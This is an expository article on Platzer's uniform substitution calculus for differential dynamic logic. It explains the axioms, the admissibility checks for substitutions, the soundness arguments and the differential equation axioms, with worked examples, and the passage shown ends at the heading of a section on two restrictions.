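# André Platzer's uniform substitution calculus for differential dynamic logic

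## Differential dynamic logic, and the difference between an axiom and an axiom schema

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal logic for stating and proving what a computer-controlled physical system can and cannot do. The computer scientist André Platzer introduced it in 2007. It describes hybrid systems, in which a controller makes decisions in separate steps while something physical moves continuously between them. The usual example is a car, whose software decides at particular instants to brake or accelerate, and whose position and speed then follow the laws of motion until the next decision. Aircraft, trains, robots and some chemical and biological processes are also hybrid systems.

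A mistake in such a controller can kill people, and test drives cover only the speeds, distances and timings that someone tried. A proof in dL covers all possible values, at least for the mathematical model. Such proofs take work because the verification problem for hybrid systems is undecidable, which means that no algorithm settles every case. Still, as Platzer recounts in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements* (2024), researchers have used dL and its relatives to verify obstacle avoidance for ground robots, an aircraft collision avoidance system of the US Federal Aviation Administration, and a train control model of the Federal Railroad Administration.

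In 2015 Platzer rebuilt the proof calculus of dL (its axioms and inference rules) around an old rule called uniform substitution. This changed what counts as an axiom, and therefore what the programmer of a theorem prover has to get right, but left the logic's treatment of controllers and motion almost unchanged.

### Hybrid programs and the two modalities

dL describes a system by a hybrid program, a small imperative program that can contain differential equations. At any moment the system is in a state, which gives every variable a real number. Running a program leads from a starting state to a final one, and often several final states are possible. The building blocks are these:

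- x := e, an assignment, instantly gives x the value of the expression e.
- ?ψ, a test, checks whether the condition ψ is true now. If it is, nothing changes; if not, the run is void.
- x′ = e & ψ lets x change continuously at the rate e, for any length of time including zero, as long as ψ stays true. The condition ψ is the evolution domain.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β.
- α; β runs α and then β.
- α∗ repeats α any number of times, including none.

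The program deliberately leaves open which branch of a choice it takes, how often a loop repeats and how long a motion lasts. Someone modeling traffic does not know whether the other driver will brake, but a proof that covers both possibilities holds either way. When a controller follows a fixed policy, the program can express it with tests, as in (?ψ; α) ∪ (?¬ψ; β), which is an ordinary if-then-else.

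Two operators, called modalities, turn programs into statements. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after all runs of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run. The first suits safety properties, such as "the train never passes the end of its track", and the second suits reaching a goal. If every attempted run of α fails a test, α has no runs and [α]φ is true for any φ. A careless model can therefore make a safety statement true without showing that the real system is safe.

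A typical safety statement has the form ψ → [α]φ, which means that if ψ holds at the start, φ holds after every run of α. The overview page *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems* on the Symbolaris site gives this example: v² ≤ 2b(m − z) → [train] z ≤ m. Here z is the train's position, v its velocity, b its braking power and m the end of the track the control centre has released to it. Since v²/2b is the braking distance, the assumption means that the train can still stop in time. Modalities can also be nested. For example, [α]⟨β⟩φ means that after every run of α, some run of β leads to a state where φ holds. A formula of this form can express that an emergency manoeuvre always remains available.

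The running example of Platzer (2016), in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, is a car:

v ≥ 2 ∧ b > 0 → [(control; motion)∗] v ≥ 0

Here "control" abbreviates the choice a := −b ∪ a := 5, and "motion" abbreviates the differential equations x′ = v, v′ = a with evolution domain v ≥ 0.

The formula means that if the car starts with a velocity v of at least 2 and the braking constant b is positive, its velocity is never negative, however many rounds of control and motion follow. In each round, the controller sets the acceleration a to either −b, which is braking, or 5. The car then moves for any length of time during which v stays at or above zero, with its position x changing at the rate v and its velocity at the rate a.

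This is a modest claim (the car never rolls backward), and the evolution domain already ensures much of it. Without that domain, a braking car in this model would stop and then reverse, unlike a real one, because v′ = −b would keep lowering v past zero. Platzer notes that similar questions, such as those about safe distances to other cars, quickly become hard.

### Axiom schemata and their side conditions

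A formula is valid if it is true in every state. There are infinitely many states, so checking them one by one cannot establish validity. A proof calculus instead starts from axioms already proved valid and derives other formulas using sound rules, which produce only valid conclusions from valid premises.

Before 2015 the axioms of dL were schemata. The schema for choice is [α ∪ β]φ ↔ [α]φ ∧ [β]φ, where α and β stand for any programs and φ for any formula. These letters are placeholders in the notation used to describe dL, not symbols of dL itself, so the schema represents infinitely many formulas. A prover cannot store them all, so it stores a procedure that decides whether a given formula fits the pattern. That procedure must, for example, reject a formula in which the condition after one branch is x ≥ 5 and after the other x ≥ 4.

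Every formula that matches the choice schema is valid, but some other schemata need side conditions. Platzer's lecture slides *Axioms & Uniform Substitutions* give the example φ → [α]φ, which means that if φ is true before program α runs, it is true afterward. The instance y ≥ 0 → [x′ = −5] y ≥ 0 is valid because the program changes only x. The instance x ≥ 0 → [x′ = −5] x ≥ 0 has the same shape but is not valid, since x can fall below zero. The schema therefore needs the side condition that α does not write any variable that φ reads.

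The assignment schema, [x := e]φ(x) ↔ φ(e), has a subtler trap. Careless replacement of x by x + y produces

[x := x + y][y := 5] x ≥ 0 ↔ [y := 5] x + y ≥ 0

and the two sides disagree. Start with x = −3 and y = 0. On the left x stays −3 and the condition fails; on the right y becomes 5 before the addition and the condition holds. The y in x + y referred to the old value, and the replacement moved it to a place where y means something else.

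The most demanding schema is the one that replaces a differential equation by its solution y(t):

[x′ = e]φ ↔ ∀t≥0 [x := y(t)]φ

The solution axiom schema replaces a differential equation with its solution at time t and requires φ to hold there for every t ≥ 0. For a braking car, [x′ = v, v′ = −b] x ≤ m becomes ∀t≥0 (−(b/2)t² + vt + x ≤ m). This formula contains only real arithmetic, for which decision procedures exist. But before a prover may take this step, its code has to check several conditions.

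1. The variable t is fresh, meaning that nothing else in the formula uses it. Suppose the model already uses t for a target position, and the statement is [x′ = 2] x ≥ t. With x = 0 and t = 10 it is false at once. The schema would turn it into ∀t≥0 (x + 2t ≥ t), which is true for x = 0, because the quantifier has swallowed the target.
2. The function y really solves the equation: its derivative must equal e with y(t) in the place of x.
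3. The solution starts where the system is, y(0) = x. The function 2t solves x′ = 2, but it starts from zero wherever x may be. With it a prover would accept [x′ = 2] x ≥ 0 even for x = −1.

Platzer's slides add two more conditions. The expression y must cover all solutions, with the initial value as a parameter. Also, φ must not mention x′, because later versions of dL treat x′ as a separate variable. Following the differential equation updates x′, but the assignment x := y(t) leaves it unchanged.

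In *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* (2012), Platzer covers the first check in one sentence: "It goes without saying that variables like t are fresh." Mathematicians can leave this condition implicit, but a prover needs code to check it, and a bug in that code can lead the prover to certify an unsafe controller. The same is true of every other side condition, and of any code that applies a schema inside a larger formula. The 2016 article describes this machinery in KeYmaera, the first dL prover, as "quite nontrivial and inflexible".

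### Axioms as single formulas

In the new calculus, an axiom is one concrete dL formula that is true in every state and under every interpretation of its symbols. It has no pattern to match or side condition to check, so the programmer just copies it into the prover. Platzer gives the following axioms for everything except differential equations, which have their own axioms. Here x̄ stands for the list of all relevant variables.

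| Name | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Duality | ⟨a⟩p(x̄) ↔ ¬[a]¬p(x̄) | Some run of a ends with p true exactly if it is not the case that all runs end with p false. |
| Assignment | [x := f]p(x) ↔ p(f) | p is true of x after x takes the value f exactly if p is true of f now. |
| Test | [?q]p ↔ (q → p) | p holds after testing q exactly if q implies p, since the test lets a run through only when q is true. |
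| Choice | [a ∪ b]p(x̄) ↔ [a]p(x̄) ∧ [b]p(x̄) | p holds after every run of "a or b" exactly if it holds after every run of a and every run of b. |
| Sequence | [a; b]p(x̄) ↔ [a][b]p(x̄) | p holds after "a, then b" exactly if, after every run of a, p holds after every run of b. |
| Iteration | [a∗]p(x̄) ↔ p(x̄) ∧ [a][a∗]p(x̄) | p holds after any number of rounds exactly if it holds now and, after one round, still holds after any number more. |
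| K | [a] (p(x̄) → q(x̄)) → ([a]p(x̄) → [a]q(x̄)) | If p implies q after every run of a, and p holds after every run, then so does q. |
| Induction | [a∗] (p(x̄) → [a]p(x̄)) → (p(x̄) → [a∗]p(x̄)) | If, however many rounds have passed, one more round preserves p, and p holds at the start, then p holds after any number of rounds. |
| Vacuous axiom | p → [a]p | A fact that depends on no variable stays true whatever a does. |
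| Generalization (a rule) | from p(x̄), infer [a]p(x̄) | If p is valid, it holds after every run of a as well. |

Generalization resembles the vacuous axiom, but it requires a premise that is true in all states. From (−x)² ≥ 0 it yields [x′ = −1] (−x)² ≥ 0, even though the program changes x. The vacuous axiom requires p to be true only in the current state, so p must not depend on anything the program changes. The calculus also has modus ponens, the usual principles for quantifiers, a decision procedure for real arithmetic, and, for convenience, two rules for replacing equals by equals.

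Proofs use most of the equivalences from left to right, to break programs into smaller parts. For example, the formula [(a := A ∪ a := −b); x′ = v, v′ = a] x ≤ m describes a car that chooses its acceleration once and then drives. The sequence axiom separates the decision from the driving, the choice axiom splits the decision into two cases, and the assignment axiom puts A into one differential equation and −b into the other. This leaves two statements about motion alone. Platzer works through this example in his 2024 article, finishing with the solution schema and arithmetic.

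The axioms in the table look much like the old schemata with Latin letters in place of Greek ones, but a, b, p, q and f are symbols of dL itself. They appear in its formulas as + and ≥ do, except that their meaning depends on an interpretation. An interpretation assigns a number to f (or a smooth function, if f takes arguments), a relation between numbers to p, and any relation between starting and final states to the program symbol a. The formula p → [a]p therefore has a definite truth value in each state under each interpretation, and one can ask whether it is valid, whereas the schema φ → [α]φ has no truth value until a particular formula replaces φ and a particular program replaces α.

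This also makes the soundness argument short. In p → [a]p, the symbol p has no arguments, so its truth depends only on the interpretation. Running a changes the state but not the interpretation, so if p was true before, it is true after. Proving the schema sound would require showing that every instance allowed by its side condition is valid.

The arguments of the symbols now do part of what the old side conditions did. Platzer's slides explain them as permissions: p has no explicit permission to depend on anything, p(x) may depend on x, and p(x̄) may depend on all variables. *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the 2015 paper that introduced the calculus, gives a pair of examples. The formula p → [x := x + 1]p is valid, but p(x) → [x := x + 1]p(x) is not, since it is false when p means "at most 5" and x starts at 4.5. Uniform substitution does the rest by replacing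 the symbols with actual programs and formulas, and it fails when a replacement would exceed its permission.

Platzer's uniform substitution calculus omits one of the older principles, the Barcan schema ∀x [α]φ → [α]∀x φ, which is sound only if x does not occur in α. A single formula with a program symbol a cannot express this condition, because an interpretation may let a read or write any variable. For example, let a be x := 0 and let p(x) be x ≥ 0. Then x ≥ 0 always holds after the assignment, so the left side of the implication is true, but the right side is false because not every number is at least zero. A result from Platzer's work on games implies that the calculus is complete without the schema.

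### How the calculus came about

The substitution rule is much older than dL. Alonzo Church stated it for first-order logic in his 1956 textbook. The rule allows one to replace a predicate symbol throughout a proved formula with another formula. Vaughan Pratt introduced dynamic logic, which has the modalities but only ordinary discrete programs, in 1976.

Platzer added differential equations in 2007, in *Differential Dynamic Logic for Verifying Parametric Hybrid Systems*, and gave the main results in *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems* (2008), with a case study on the European Train Control System. Both papers used a sequent calculus, in which proofs work backward from the goal and split it up with a rule for each operator. KeYmaera implemented this calculus, which Platzer had tuned for automation. The 2012 paper replaced it with a much simpler Hilbert-style calculus, which has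 a short list of axiom schemata and very few rules. This version had no implementation by 2015.

The work on uniform substitution grew out of a related project, a logic for games in which two players with opposed aims control a hybrid system. In *Differential Game Logic*, Platzer (2014) stated Church's rule, remarked that it turns axioms into axiom schemas, and left its extension to symbols for whole programs to a follow-up. That follow-up was the 2015 paper, which he presented at CADE, the main conference on automated deduction, where the new prover KeYmaera X was also introduced. The full journal version appeared online in August 2016 and in print in 2017, so citations give either year. Its title includes the word "complete" because it proves that the finite list of axioms suffices to derive every valid formula of dL, given the truths of a simpler base logic.

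## How uniform substitution works and when it must refuse

The uniform substitution rule, US, has one premise and one conclusion: from a formula φ, infer σ(φ). Here σ is a substitution, a list that pairs symbols with the expressions that will replace them, and σ(φ) is the result of making all these replacements throughout φ at once. For example, take the choice axiom [a ∪ b]p(x̄) ↔ [a]p(x̄) ∧ [b]p(x̄), and replace a by x := 2x, b by y′ = 3 and p(x̄) by x > y. The result is

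[x := 2x ∪ y′ = 3] x > y ↔ [x := 2x] x > y ∧ [y′ = 3] x > y

Substitution is easy to get wrong, even though it looks like plain search and replace. Platzer (2019) recalls in *Uniform Substitution At One Fell Swoop* that even prominent logicians made several false starts before Church. Substitution goes wrong when a replacement carries a variable into a place where that variable has a different value, so much of the algorithm consists of checks for such places.

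### The algorithm

A substitution can replace function symbols by terms, predicate symbols by formulas and program symbols by hybrid programs. If a symbol takes an argument, its replacement has to show where the argument goes, and a dot marks these positions. Take the entry p(·) ↦ x + ·² ≥ · as an example. When the algorithm reaches p with some argument, it first applies σ to the argument and then puts the result in place of each dot. In an example from Platzer (2018), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Game Logic*, this entry turns

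p(4y) → ∃y p(x² + y)

into

x + (4y)² ≥ 4y → ∃y x + (x² + y)² ≥ x² + y

The replacement brings in a new x, which is harmless because nothing in the formula binds x. The entry p(·) ↦ y + ·² ≥ · would cause a problem because its new y would refer to the outer y on the left of the formula's arrow and to the quantified y on the right. The y in the argument x² + y may stay because it was already under the quantifier before the substitution.

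The algorithm works through the rest of the formula operator by operator, applying σ to the parts. Some operators trigger a check:

| Expression | Part to check | Variables that replacements must not bring in there |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x φ, ∃x φ | φ | x |
| [α]φ, ⟨α⟩φ | φ | the bound variables of σ(α) |
| α; β | β | the bound variables of σ(α) |
| α∗ | α | the bound variables of σ(α) |
| x′ = θ & ψ | θ and ψ | x and x′ |
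| (θ)′ | θ | all variables |

The table includes the loop because one iteration can change variables that the next iteration reads. The last row covers the differential (θ)′, a term that describes how the value of θ changes locally. Assignments, tests, choices, arithmetic and the connectives ¬ and ∧ need no check.

If σ passes every check, it is admissible for φ. Otherwise it clashes, σ(φ) is undefined, and the prover cannot take the step. As Platzer teaches in *Axioms & Uniform Substitutions*, a substitution must not introduce a free variable where it would become bound.

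The checks are no stricter than necessary in two respects. First, they use the bound variables of σ(α), the program after replacement. A bare program symbol a might write any variable, but after x′ = −1 replaces it, the resulting program writes only x and x′. Second, they count only the free variables in replacements for function and predicate symbols that occur in the part being checked. The variables of a replacement program do not count, because a program reads the current state whenever it runs.

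### Free, bound and must-bound variables

The free variables of an expression are those its value depends on, and the bound variables of a program are those it may change. These definitions range over all states and interpretations, so a prover cannot apply them directly and instead computes somewhat larger sets from the syntax. Platzer proves that these sets always include the exact ones, which is enough for soundness.

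US sometimes refuses a substitution that would be sound. For example, the program x := x never changes x, but x still counts as bound because the program assigns to it. US therefore cannot derive x ≥ 0 → [x := x] x ≥ 0 from p → [a]p, although the formula is valid. A user can still prove it with the assignment axiom.

Quantifiers are simple: the free variables of ∀x φ are those of φ without x. By analogy, one might take the free variables of [α]φ to be those of α, together with those of φ that α does not bind. This would be unsound, as the following formula shows:

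[x := 1 ∪ y := 2] x ≥ 1

The program binds both x and y, so under the analogy the formula has no free variables and should have the same truth value in every state. But it is true if x starts at 5 and false if x starts at 0, because the branch y := 2 leaves x unchanged. A prover with the wrong definition would allow this formula to replace p and x := 0 to replace a in p → [a]p. The resulting implication is false when x starts at 5, because the formula is true before the assignment and false after it.

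The correct definition removes only the must-bound variables, which the program writes on every path. For a choice, these are the variables that both branches write, and for a sequence, those that at least one part writes. A loop has none, since it may run zero times. In the car example of the previous section, the formula's free variables are v, b and x, but not the acceleration a, because both branches of the controller write a before the motion reads it. In the 2015 paper, Platzer notes that removing nothing would also be sound but less precise.

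### Instances that pass and instances that clash

In the vacuous axiom p → [a]p, the program symbol a can be replaced by x′ = −1, which binds x and x′. Replacing p by y > 0 is then allowed because y > 0 does not mention either variable, and the result is y > 0 → [x′ = −1] y > 0. Replacing p by x ≥ 0 clashes because x is bound. The resulting formula would be false at x = 1, since x reaches −1 after 2 seconds.

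The replacement for p can itself contain programs. Suppose a is replaced by x′ := 5x, which changes only the variable x′. Platzer then allows [x′ = x² − 2x + 2] x ≥ 1 as a replacement for p. This formula contains x′, but x′ is not free in it because the differential equation sets x′ regardless of its earlier value. The formula (x − 1)′ ≥ 0 clashes because (x − 1)′ equals x′, so x′ is free. If x = −1 and x′ = 1, this formula is true before the assignment but false afterward, when x′ is −5.

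The assignment axiom [x := f]p(x) ↔ p(f) shows how much depends on the placeholder. Let x + 1 replace f. With p(·) ↦ (· ≠ y) the result is

[x := x + 1] x ≠ y ↔ x + 1 ≠ y

and both sides compare the old x plus one with y. With p(·) ↦ (· ≠ x) the result would be

[x := x + 1] x ≠ x ↔ x + 1 ≠ x

The left side is always false, because x cannot differ from itself after the assignment. The right side is true for every number, so the equivalence is false in every state. US clashes because the x in the replacement for p refers to the new value inside the scope of the assignment and the old value outside it. The x in x + 1 causes no clash, since f does not occur within that scope.

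The same substitution is admissible for [y := f]p(2y) ↔ [y := f]p(2f) because nothing in that formula binds x, so whether a substitution clashes depends on both the substitution and the formula.

One also can't judge a replacement by the text it produces in one place. If x² − 1 replaces f, then p(·) ↦ (· ≥ ·) and p(·) ↦ (· ≥ x) both turn the left side of the assignment axiom into [x := x² − 1] x ≥ x, which is always true. On the right side, the first replacement for p gives x² − 1 ≥ x² − 1, which is also always true, but the second gives x² − 1 ≥ x, which is false for x = 0. Platzer marks the second replacement as a clash.

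The previous section described a careless use of the assignment schema, with x := x + y followed by y := 5. US rejects it while constructing the right side of the schema. The substitution replaces f with x + y and p(·) with [y := 5] · ≥ 0, so the algorithm must put x + y in place of the dot. This step is itself a uniform substitution with its own checks, and it clashes because [y := 5] binds y, which occurs in x + y.

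In axioms with p(x̄), such as the choice axiom, p takes all variables as arguments. Its replacement therefore has no free variables beyond those arguments, so any formula can be substituted for p(x̄).

Differential equations can hide a clash much better. The following equivalence, from Platzer's 2019 article, means that adding an equation for y makes no difference to whether x can reach 1:

⟨x′ = f(x), y′ = a(x)y⟩ x ≥ 1 ↔ ⟨x′ = f(x)⟩ x ≥ 1

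Here a is a function symbol. The added equation is linear in y, so its solution exists for as long as the solution for x does. Suppose x² replaces f(x). Replacing a(x) by zx² is allowed because no equation changes the new variable z, and x is an argument of a. Replacing a(x) by zy clashes because the added equation binds y.

If the substitution were not refused, the added equation would become y′ = zy², which is no longer linear. With initial values x = y = 1/2 and z = 2, x on its own follows 1/(2 − t) and reaches 1 at time 1. But y follows 1/(2 − 2t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1, so no solution of the combined system lasts until x reaches 1. This makes the right side true and the left side false.

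### Why the rule is sound

Platzer's soundness proof matches each replacement in the syntax with a change of interpretation. For any interpretation I and any state, the adjoint interpretation is the same as I, except that each replaced symbol has the meaning its replacement has in that state. If x = 7 and y = 3 in that state, then with f ↦ x + 1 the adjoint interprets f as 8, and with p(·) ↦ (· ≠ y) it makes p true of every number except 3. It interprets a program symbol by the runs of the program that replaces it.

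The central lemma is that σ(φ) is true in a state under I exactly if φ is true in that state under the adjoint. If φ is valid, it is true in every state under every interpretation, including the adjoint. By the lemma, σ(φ) is then true in the chosen state under I. Since the state and I were arbitrary, σ(φ) is valid.

The proof of the lemma, by induction on the structure of formulas and programs, uses admissibility. Whether [α]φ is true in a state ν depends on whether φ is true in the states ω that α can reach. The induction hypothesis for φ in ω gives the adjoint for ω, but the lemma requires the adjoint for ν, because the whole formula is evaluated in one interpretation. The two adjoints can differ only if ν and ω differ on free variables of the replacements, and a run of σ(α) changes only the bound variables of σ(α). If the substitution is admissible, these sets of variables do not overlap,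 so the adjoints agree on all the symbols in φ.

The axiom is valid for every meaning of p, provided that p has the same meaning throughout. Substituting (· ≠ x) for p(·) causes a clash because it would give p two meanings. If x = 0 before the assignment x := x + 1, then p would have to be true of everything except 0 outside the scope of the assignment, and of everything except 1 inside it.

Differentials need the strictest check for a similar reason. The value of (θ)′ depends on how θ changes with each of its variables, so the adjoint must be the same in all neighbouring states.

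### Instantiating rules and whole proofs

The calculus also has to instantiate rules, such as generalization. Instantiating a finished proof as a whole is also useful, because it avoids repeating the proof for each case. Platzer proves a second theorem that allows both under two conditions.

First, the inference must be locally sound, meaning that its conclusion is valid in every interpretation in which all its premises are valid. Ordinary soundness is weaker because it guarantees the conclusion only if the premises are valid in all interpretations.

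The other condition is that the substitution must introduce no free variables. Suppose σ(φ) is valid in I. By the lemma, φ is then true in each state under the adjoint for that state, and the adjoint may differ between states. Local soundness can only be applied if a single interpretation makes φ true in all states. When the replacements have no free variables, all the adjoints are the same interpretation, so φ is true in all states under it.

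The inference from p(x) to p(y) shows why this condition is needed. It is locally sound, since p(x) is valid in an interpretation only if p is true of every number there. Substituting p(·) ↦ (· = x) would turn it into an inference from x = x, which is valid, to y = x, which is not. The checks in the table would not rule this out, because no operator here binds a variable.

The uniform substitution rule (US) is sound but not locally sound, and careless use of it inside a proof can lead to false conclusions. Platzer's example starts from the unproved premise f(x) = 0.

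1. US replaces f(·) by 1 and derives 1 = 0.
2. The formula 1 = 0 → [x′ = 2] x < 5 is valid, because its assumption is false.
3. Modus ponens yields [x′ = 2] x < 5.

This inference is sound because its premise, f(x) = 0, is not valid, so the inference guarantees nothing about its conclusion. But instantiating the whole proof with f(·) ↦ 0 turns the premise into 0 = 0, which is trivially provable, and leaves the conclusion unchanged because it does not contain f. This would prove that x remains below 5 forever while growing at rate 2.

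Step 1 relied on the premise for every f, but the later substitution supplies it for only one. The theorem therefore does not apply to a proof that has used US on an unproved premise. Using US on a proved premise is safe because that premise is valid in all interpretations. If a proof has no open premises, US can instantiate its conclusion directly, with free variables allowed.

### Later versions of the rule

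The first major extension was to differential game logic, whose players are Angel and Demon. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel has a strategy for reaching φ in the game α, and substitutions can replace game symbols with games. In 2018 Platzer kept the rule but had to redefine free and bound variables. The old definitions compare the start of a run with its end, but the outcome of a game depends on how both players respond to each other. The new definitions use winning regions, the sets of states from which Angel can force a win.

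A variable x is bound if, from some state, Angel can reach some goal but cannot reach it with x ending at its initial value. It is free if, for some goal that does not depend on x, changing only x can turn a state from which Angel can reach the goal into one from which Angel cannot. With this theory, the change to the prover core of KeYmaera X took about 10 lines of code.

Platzer's 2019 article, also set in game logic, changes the algorithm to avoid repeated work. At every sequence α; β, the older version computes σ(α), collects its bound variables and checks all of β. If β contains further sequences, it checks their parts again. The one-pass algorithm checks only when it replaces a function or predicate symbol. As it moves through the formula, it keeps a set of taboo variables and adds the variables that each quantifier or program binds. At each replacement, it only has to compare the free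 variables being introduced with this set.

When x′ = −1 replaces a in p → [a]p, the taboo set is empty at the first p. The program then adds x and x′ to the set. As before, the second p can therefore be replaced by y > 0 but not by x ≥ 0, which contains x. The running time grows linearly with the size of the output. Provers of this kind spend most of their inferences on uniform substitution, so its speed affects nearly every proof.

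Platzer had suspected earlier that one pass would suffice for dL, but gave up the idea because he found no soundness argument. When the checks come later, the old proof no longer works operator by operator. A stronger lemma solved this problem by relating σ(φ) to φ both in the state that determines the adjoint and in every state that differs from it only in taboo variables.

*Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) adopts the one-pass algorithm for a logic that can compare programs. The logic adds the formula α ≤ β, which means that β can reach every state that α can reach. Substitution in this formula is simple. The algorithm processes both programs with the same taboo set and discards the taboos they add, because a refinement binds no variables in what follows it.

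The free variables of a refinement were harder to define. In ?true ≤ x := 1, neither program reads x, but the formula is true only if x is already 1. The free variables therefore have to include every variable that at least one of the programs may write, unless both must write it.

Prebet and Platzer also give an example where a proof works with a function symbol but would fail with the concrete term that later replaces it. The program x := ∗ assigns an arbitrary value to x. They prove that x := f; x := ∗ is equivalent to x := ∗ by way of the program x := ∗; ?x = f; x := ∗. If they had started with x + 1 in place of f, the middle program would contain the impossible test x = x + 1 and the proof would fail. But once they have proved the equivalence for the symbol f, US yields it for x + 1 as well.

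*Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) uses an older, narrower form of the uniform substitution rule, which only replaces a predicate symbol with a formula. Its logic has no symbols for games, so most of its axioms are still schemata with side conditions. Choice, for example, needs one schema for coalitions that include the player who chooses and another for coalitions that do not. For differential equations, the logic returns to the solution schema.

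## Proving properties of differential equations without solving them

The old solution schema turns a statement about a differential equation into a statement about its solution, but solutions are often more complicated than the equations. Platzer gives some examples in his lecture slides *Differential Equations & Differential Invariants*. With x₀ as the initial value, x′ = x has the solution x₀eᵗ, and x′ = x² has the solution x₀/(1 − tx₀), which is undefined at t = 1/x₀. The equation only describes how x changes at each point, and that is enough for many safety proofs. For example, if x is at least 1 now and can only grow from there, it will stay at least 1.

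To reason this way, the calculus needs axioms about rates of change. An axiom must be true in every state, but a state gives each variable a number at a single instant. A time derivative depends on values at neighbouring instants, so it has no meaning in a single state.

### Differentials

Platzer gets around this by giving every variable x a companion variable x′, whose value is part of the state like any other. The differential of a term e is then

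(e)′ = the sum, over all variables x, of ∂e/∂x · x′

The partial derivative ∂e/∂x measures how fast e changes as x changes, and x′ is the rate at which x changes. Both have values in a single state. For example, (x²)′ is 2x · x′, so its value is 30 in a state with x = 3 and x′ = 5.

Outside a differential equation, x′ can be any number, but while one runs, x′ equals the time derivative of x. Platzer uses this to prove the central lemma, which states that the value of the differential (e)′ equals the time derivative of e at each moment along any solution that lasts longer than an instant. The proof uses the chain rule. The lemma requires every variable in e to have its own differential equation, since the primed version of a variable without one could have any value. Constants such as a braking force can instead be written as function symbols without arguments, whose differential is zero.

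Five axioms compute differentials:

- Constants: (f)′ = 0
- Variables: (x)′ = x′
- Sums: (f(x̄) + g(x̄))′ = (f(x̄))′ + (g(x̄))′
- Products: (f(x̄) · g(x̄))′ = (f(x̄))′ · g(x̄) + f(x̄) · (g(x̄))′
- Chain rule: [y := g(x)][y′ := 1] ((f(g(x)))′ = (f(y))′ · (g(x))′)

The two assignments in the chain rule make (f(y))′ equal to the ordinary derivative of f at g(x). A prover can compute the differential of any polynomial without search by applying these axioms from left to right.

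### The six axioms for differential equations

The table writes D for the program x′ = f(x) & q(x), which follows the equation x′ = f(x) inside the evolution domain q(x).

| Name | Formula | What only this axiom can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening, DW | [D]q(x) | Use the evolution domain: it holds after every run. |
| Cut, DC | [D]r(x) → ([D]p(x) ↔ [x′ = f(x) & q(x) ∧ r(x)]p(x)) | Change the evolution domain, by adding a condition r that always holds anyway. |
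| Effect, DE | [D]p(x, x′) ↔ [D][x′ := f(x)]p(x, x′) | Use the right-hand side of the equation, by putting it in place of x′. |
| Invariant, DI | (q(x) → [D](p(x))′) → ([D]p(x) ↔ [?q(x)]p(x)) | Reduce truth after the motion to truth at the start. |
| Ghost, DG | [D]p(x) ↔ ∃y [y′ = a(x)y + b(x), x′ = f(x) & q(x)]p(x) | Add or remove a differential equation. |
| Constant solution, DS | [x′ = f & q(x)]p(x) ↔ ∀t≥0 (∀s (0≤s≤t → q(x + s·f)) → [x := x + t·f]p(x)) | Replace a differential equation with its solution when the rate f is constant. |

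DS is also the axiom that proofs about ⟨α⟩ ultimately need. Apart from DW, the other differential equation axioms only turn one statement about a differential equation into another, and the general rules that complete the proofs of such statements for [α] are unsound for ⟨α⟩.

The axiom DI contains the differential of a formula, (p(x))′, which for an inequality e ≥ k is (e)′ ≥ (k)′. The axiom is sound because of the lemma and the mean value theorem. If e − k starts at zero or above and its time derivative is never negative, it can't become negative later. Platzer describes this as induction on the right-hand side of the differential equation in *Lecture Notes on Ghosts & Differential Ghosts*.

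### A proof without a solution

Platzer's example is the formula x·x ≥ 1 → [x′ = x³] x·x ≥ 1. The proof works backward from this goal:

1. The condition holds at the start, so by DI it is enough to prove [x′ = x³](x·x ≥ 1)′, which is [x′ = x³] (x·x)′ ≥ 0.
2. DE inserts the right-hand side: [x′ = x³][x′ := x³] (x·x)′ ≥ 0.
3. Uniform substitution puts x for both f(x̄) and g(x̄) in the product axiom. Together with (x)′ = x′ this gives (x·x)′ = x′·x + x·x′, so the goal becomes [x′ = x³][x′ := x³] x′·x + x·x′ ≥ 0.
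4. Generalization removes the differential equation, which leaves [x′ := x³] x′·x + x·x′ ≥ 0.
5. The assignment axiom puts x³ in place of x′, which leaves x³·x + x·x³ ≥ 0.

The last formula is 2x⁴ ≥ 0, which is true for every real number.

If x starts at 2, the solution is 2/√(1 − 8t). It reaches 10 at t = 0.12 and grows without limit as t approaches 1/8, which NYU's course notes *Blow-up* (2026) call a finite blow-up time. The solution schema quantifies over all t ≥ 0, but this solution exists only for t < 1/8. The proof above does not use the solution, and it covers every starting value with x² ≥ 1, including negative ones.

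KeYmaera's calculus did all of this in one built-in step. In the new calculus, a tactic can combine the axioms, so the user still sees one step. A tactic can also postpone decisions. In a variant of the proof, Platzer writes j(x, x′) for the unknown differential, which leaves the premises j(x, x³) ≥ 0 and (x·x)′ = j(x, x′) open. He then computes the differential and substitutes it for j throughout the proof. The same technique can leave a loop invariant open until its requirements are known.

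DI alone doesn't always succeed. Fulton (2017), in *Ghosts & Differential Ghosts*, gives the example x > 0 → [x′ = −x] x > 0, which is true because x decays toward zero without reaching it. DI would require −x ≥ 0, which is false for positive x. A differential ghost, an extra variable that exists only for the proof, solves this. The ghost y follows y′ = y/2, with its initial value chosen so that xy² = 1. The differential of xy² is x′y² + 2xyy′, which becomes −xy² + xy² = 0. So xy² stays at 1, which is possible only if x is positive.

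### Getting the solution schema back

When an equation has a usable solution, the axioms can recover the old schema as a sequence of proof steps. Platzer shows this for x′ = v, v′ = a, where the goal is to prove x ≥ 0 given that a and the initial values v₀ and x₀ are nonnegative.

1. DG adds a clock, t′ = 1, which starts at 0.
2. DC adds v = v₀ + at to the evolution domain. This creates a side proof by DI, in which the differentials of the two sides must agree: a = a·1.
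3. DC then adds x = x₀ + v₀t + (a/2)t². The side proof has to show v = v₀ + at, and DW supplies it, since it is now part of the evolution domain.
4. DW makes the solution available after the run, so the goal x ≥ 0 becomes x₀ + v₀t + (a/2)t² ≥ 0.
5. The goal no longer mentions x or v. DC in reverse drops the added conditions, and DG in reverse drops first x′ = v and then v′ = a.
6. Only t′ = 1 is left. DS solves it, and real arithmetic proves the result for all t ≥ 0.

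With the schema, soundness depended on the code that found the solution and checked its side conditions. Here the candidate solution can come from an untrusted program. If it is wrong, a side proof fails in step 2 or 3, and the prover does not accept a false result. The method also works if only some of the equations in a system have a solution that dL can express.

### Two restrictions

Two details of these axioms look arbitrary until one tries to change them.

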